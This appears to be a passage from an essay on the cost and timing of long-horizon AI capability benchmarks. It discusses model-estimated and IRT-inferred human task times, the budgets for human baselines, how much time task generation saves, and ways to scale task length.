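Baselines are the largest single cost in the example, so builders have a strong incentive to replace them. A METR researcher has suggested using calibrated models to judge task difficulty. A builder would compare a model's estimates with measured times on some tasks, correct for the model's errors, and use the corrected estimates for the remaining tasks. METR is also looking at observational data and more scalable ways of collecting human times.

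Models estimated all the human completion times for WeirdML, a set of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, because its creator couldn't afford to pay people to attempt them. He asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a median AI researcher without AI assistance would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%. The models saw the full task description and, where available, examples of code that had reached different scores.

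The models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at them, the creator estimated three of the problems himself. The models' figures were about three times his at the lowest score and eight times his at the highest. He thinks the models were too high on the hardest scores, because a person with weeks to spare could find other ways to solve the problem, such as labelling the data by hand. But his figures were also guesses, and nobody has timed a person on any of the problems.

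With the models' estimates, WeirdML's time horizons rise from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Adjusting the models' estimates to match those of WeirdML's creator lowers the horizons by a factor of three to eight, which brings them close to METR's. The creator thinks this agreement is probably a coincidence.

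The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons, but only against some kinds of error. Suppose that a model's estimate $\hat{h}$ is related to the true human time *h* by

$$\hat{h} = k\,h^{\gamma}$$

The constant *k* scales every horizon equally, so it doesn't affect the doubling time. If γ is above 1, however, the model's estimates inflate long tasks relative to short ones, and the apparent doubling time is the true one divided by γ. In WeirdML, the adjustment lengthened the doubling time from 4.8 months to 5.7, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.2. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this value is only an illustration. If a model with this γ estimated 4-hour tasks correctly, it would estimate about 1,000 hours for a 400-hour task.

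WeirdML also gave inconsistent horizons at different scores. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon when the fit used the highest scores than when it used the lowest, and adjusting the time estimates widened the gap. This may be because goals that take a person equally long can require either a lot of routine code, which models write quickly, or an unusual insight. Better time estimates would not remove that difference.

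### Inferring human times from model results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, infer human times from which models pass which tasks. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. The probability that model *j* passes task *i* is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

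These difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues used METR's 170 tasks with known human times to convert them into hours. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time and accounted for 81% of the variation in that logarithm. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Once this relation is known, researchers can estimate the human time for a new task from model results alone.

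BRIDGE also predicted completion times for tasks outside METR's set. SWE-bench Verified places its tasks in four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. BRIDGE's predictions matched these bands better than direct estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were too close together to separate the longer tasks. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, 92.3% of BRIDGE's predictions were within a factor of two of the first solvers' time. The two models put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times, even though their prompts included example tasks with known times.

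The Cybench result is encouraging, but it may rest on few tasks. The 92.3% figure could come from as few as 13, in which case the true share could be as low as 64%, at 95% confidence. The predictions also explained only 45% of the variation in human times. More importantly, Liu and colleagues excluded all challenges that no model solved, because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable.

That exclusion removes the tasks a long-horizon suite needs most. If every model fails a task, the results are equally consistent with it taking a person 50 hours or 5,000. The method still produces a difficulty estimate, but the estimate depends on the statistical assumptions built into the fit. Liu and colleagues found that difficulty estimates barely changed when they randomly deleted half of the results (rank correlation 0.97). But in a new suite of very long tasks, the missing information isn't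 random, because nearly all the weaker models will have failed everything.

Inferring human times from model results also makes the time horizon partly circular. If a one-hour task has a verifier that rejects most correct solutions, models will usually fail it, so the method will assign it a long human time. A task that models have memorised will be assigned a short time because they usually pass it. Success will then fall as inferred time increases, partly because the times were inferred from success. BRIDGE's six-month doubling time is close to METR's original seven months, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because METR's human times set BRIDGE's scale.

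A reasonable compromise is to time people on some of the tasks and use their results to correct the estimates for the rest. If a builder pays for *m* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the variance of the average correction, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_J^2 + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_J$ is how much the judge's error varies between tasks, and $\sigma_P$ is how much people's times vary on the same task. For a fixed number of attempts, timing one person on each of 24 tasks is better than timing three people on each of 8. Twenty-four attempts at 40-hour tasks cost $96,000, while three attempts at each of the 30 tasks in the example cost $360,000.

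The timed tasks should include some of the longest, because a correction measured on 4-hour tasks may not hold at 40 hours. If only one person attempts a task and gives up, builders learn only a lower limit on how long it takes. Builders should also publish which times they measured and which they estimated, so readers can check whether the result depends on the estimates.

### How much lead time generation saves

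With a doubling time of four months, a suite that takes six months to prepare meets models with

$$2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$$

times the horizon they had at the start.

Generation shortens only some stages of those six months. In the illustration below, it cuts the time to write the tasks and verifiers from two months to about a week. In the last column, calibrated estimates also replace most of the baselines. The stage lengths are assumptions and would differ between projects.

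| Stage | By hand (months) | Generated tasks (months) | Generated tasks and mostly estimated times (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure and finding sources | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing tasks and verifiers | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Checking and repairing tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human baselines | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Running the first evaluation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
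| Growth in the models' horizon | 2.8 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |

Even if generation took no time, the other four months would be long enough for the horizon to double. Checking could also take longer, since a generator can produce faulty tasks faster than people can review them.

People who build benchmarks have made similar guesses about the overall speed-up. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, Tom Adamczewski, the main engineer behind MirrorCode, estimated that AI had made his work about twice as fast. He gave the number reluctantly, noting that METR's research had found that people judge such speed-ups poorly. Doubling the speed would cut six months to three, and the growth in the horizon over that period to 1.7 times. He spoke before MirrorCode's release in June 2026, and stronger models may help more.

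Adamczewski distinguishes work that more people can share from work that has to happen in sequence. He thinks three engineers would have finished MirrorCode much faster than he did, but is unsure whether a team of 20 would gain as much by growing to 50 or 100. Adding people also doesn't shorten a single 40-hour baseline.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, finds that ideas are the main bottleneck. His example is *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. Many mathematicians can contribute at once, although Burnham reviews every problem himself. Some of the mathematicians use AI to help write the checking programs. But Burnham has not been impressed by the problems that models suggest, because few are unsolved, interesting and checkable.

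Adamczewski had a similar experience with MirrorCode. Models were bad at choosing programs to copy, but they could list so many that he could pick out the good ones. The lists had already improved during the project with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Burnham expects that in six months to three years, probably nearer three, someone will be able to ask a model for a benchmark in a given field and get a finished one.

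### Small benchmarks and human grading

Burnham recommends publishing smaller benchmarks more often to reduce the risk of long preparation. A builder would begin by giving a coding agent one of the hardest planned tasks. If the agent solves it, the builder can change direction before spending months on the rest. Ten tasks are enough to show that an agent already solves nearly everything, but too few to measure a pass rate precisely. At a true rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points.

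Small benchmarks aren't always the better choice. Burnham also praises GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and tested on one another. It was expensive to make, but by his account it remained useful from late 2023 until the winter of 2025, even after the arrival of reasoning models that quickly saturated several mathematics benchmarks. Careful work can therefore be worth the expense if builders aim well beyond what current models can do. Burnham adds that people can still learn something about models' abilities from a benchmark the models saturate on release. He is right, but such a benchmark can't measure the next model's improvement.

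Both men see a larger role for human grading. Paying experts to grade a thousand short answers was once far too expensive, but a long-horizon benchmark may have only a few expensive runs. Four hours of grading at $100 an hour would add 2% to the cost of a $20,000 run. Human grading would also remove the need for a verifier that anticipates every acceptable result, so builders could start testing sooner and include work that no program can grade. But some of the delay would move from building the suite to scoring it, and evaluators could no longer test a new model within hours of its release.

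### Whether human hours are still worth measuring

Baselines become more expensive as tasks lengthen, even if the tasks are written faster. If the horizon doubles every four months, tasks have to become eight times longer each year to keep up. Three baselines on each of 30 tasks cost $360,000 at 40 hours per task. A year later, at 320 hours per task, they would cost $2.9 million.

Burnham suggests judging benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue. Adamczewski argues that the benefits of good tests may rise along with their costs, because a benchmark would be extremely valuable if it were the only one not saturated. These are good reasons to spend more, but the cost of baselines would remain a constant share of revenue only if revenue also grew eightfold every year.

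Time is a stricter limit than money. The models' horizon doubles in about four months, which is also how long a single baseline of a 700-hour task takes at full-time working hours. If the trend continued, models would go from a 16-hour horizon to a 700-hour one in about 22 months.

The METR researcher who proposed difficulty judges expects human hours to become less useful even before then, partly because he thinks how much AI speeds up real work matters more. He considers it plausible that next year METR will be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times more productive, but will not be able to tell whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours. Generated tasks would contribute little to measuring speed-up, which would need different evidence, such as studies of people working with and without AI. Without human times, a suite could still compare models by reporting pass rates on tasks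 of increasing size or depth, but readers could no longer convert the scores into hours of work.

### Making longer tasks instead of faster ones

Builders of generation pipelines are more optimistic, because some pipelines can make tasks harder without new design work. Shen and colleagues tested this on a problem in which an agent chooses items to stock over several periods with limited shelf space and one shared budget. When they increased the size from 6 items over 5 periods to 11 items over 11 periods, an untrained 35-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.432 to 0.085. A frozen copy of the same model still generated valid environments at every size. They conclude that the supply of environments could expand as models improve.

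Training can quickly remove that difficulty. In the same experiment, after training on environments of the largest size, the model scored 0.946 on new ones, so they would no longer have been a hard test for it. Shen and colleagues also scaled only one family of problems, and adding items and periods doesn't necessarily create a task that would take a person days.

MirrorCode applies the same idea to software. Adamczewski chose program copying because the setup stays the same whether the original has ten lines or tens of millions, so builders can extend the suite by choosing larger programs. This avoids most of the work of inventing tasks, but how long they would take a person remains uncertain. He called his estimate of several weeks for one 16,000-line program "extremely speculative".

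Making tasks longer extends a suite's useful life more than preparing them faster. If a suite's ceiling is ten times the horizon when preparation starts, the suite is useful for 7.3 months after six months of preparation, or 9 months after 4.25 months of preparation. Each month saved in preparation adds one month of use, while doubling the ceiling adds four.

Generation has so far worked best on the easier part of this problem, producing short tasks quickly and cheaply, some of them with many dependent steps. But the projects in MirrorCode and SWE-Marathon that might take a person weeks still came from people. Until generators can produce sound tasks of that length, they will save the least time in the range where METR's suite ran out of tasks.
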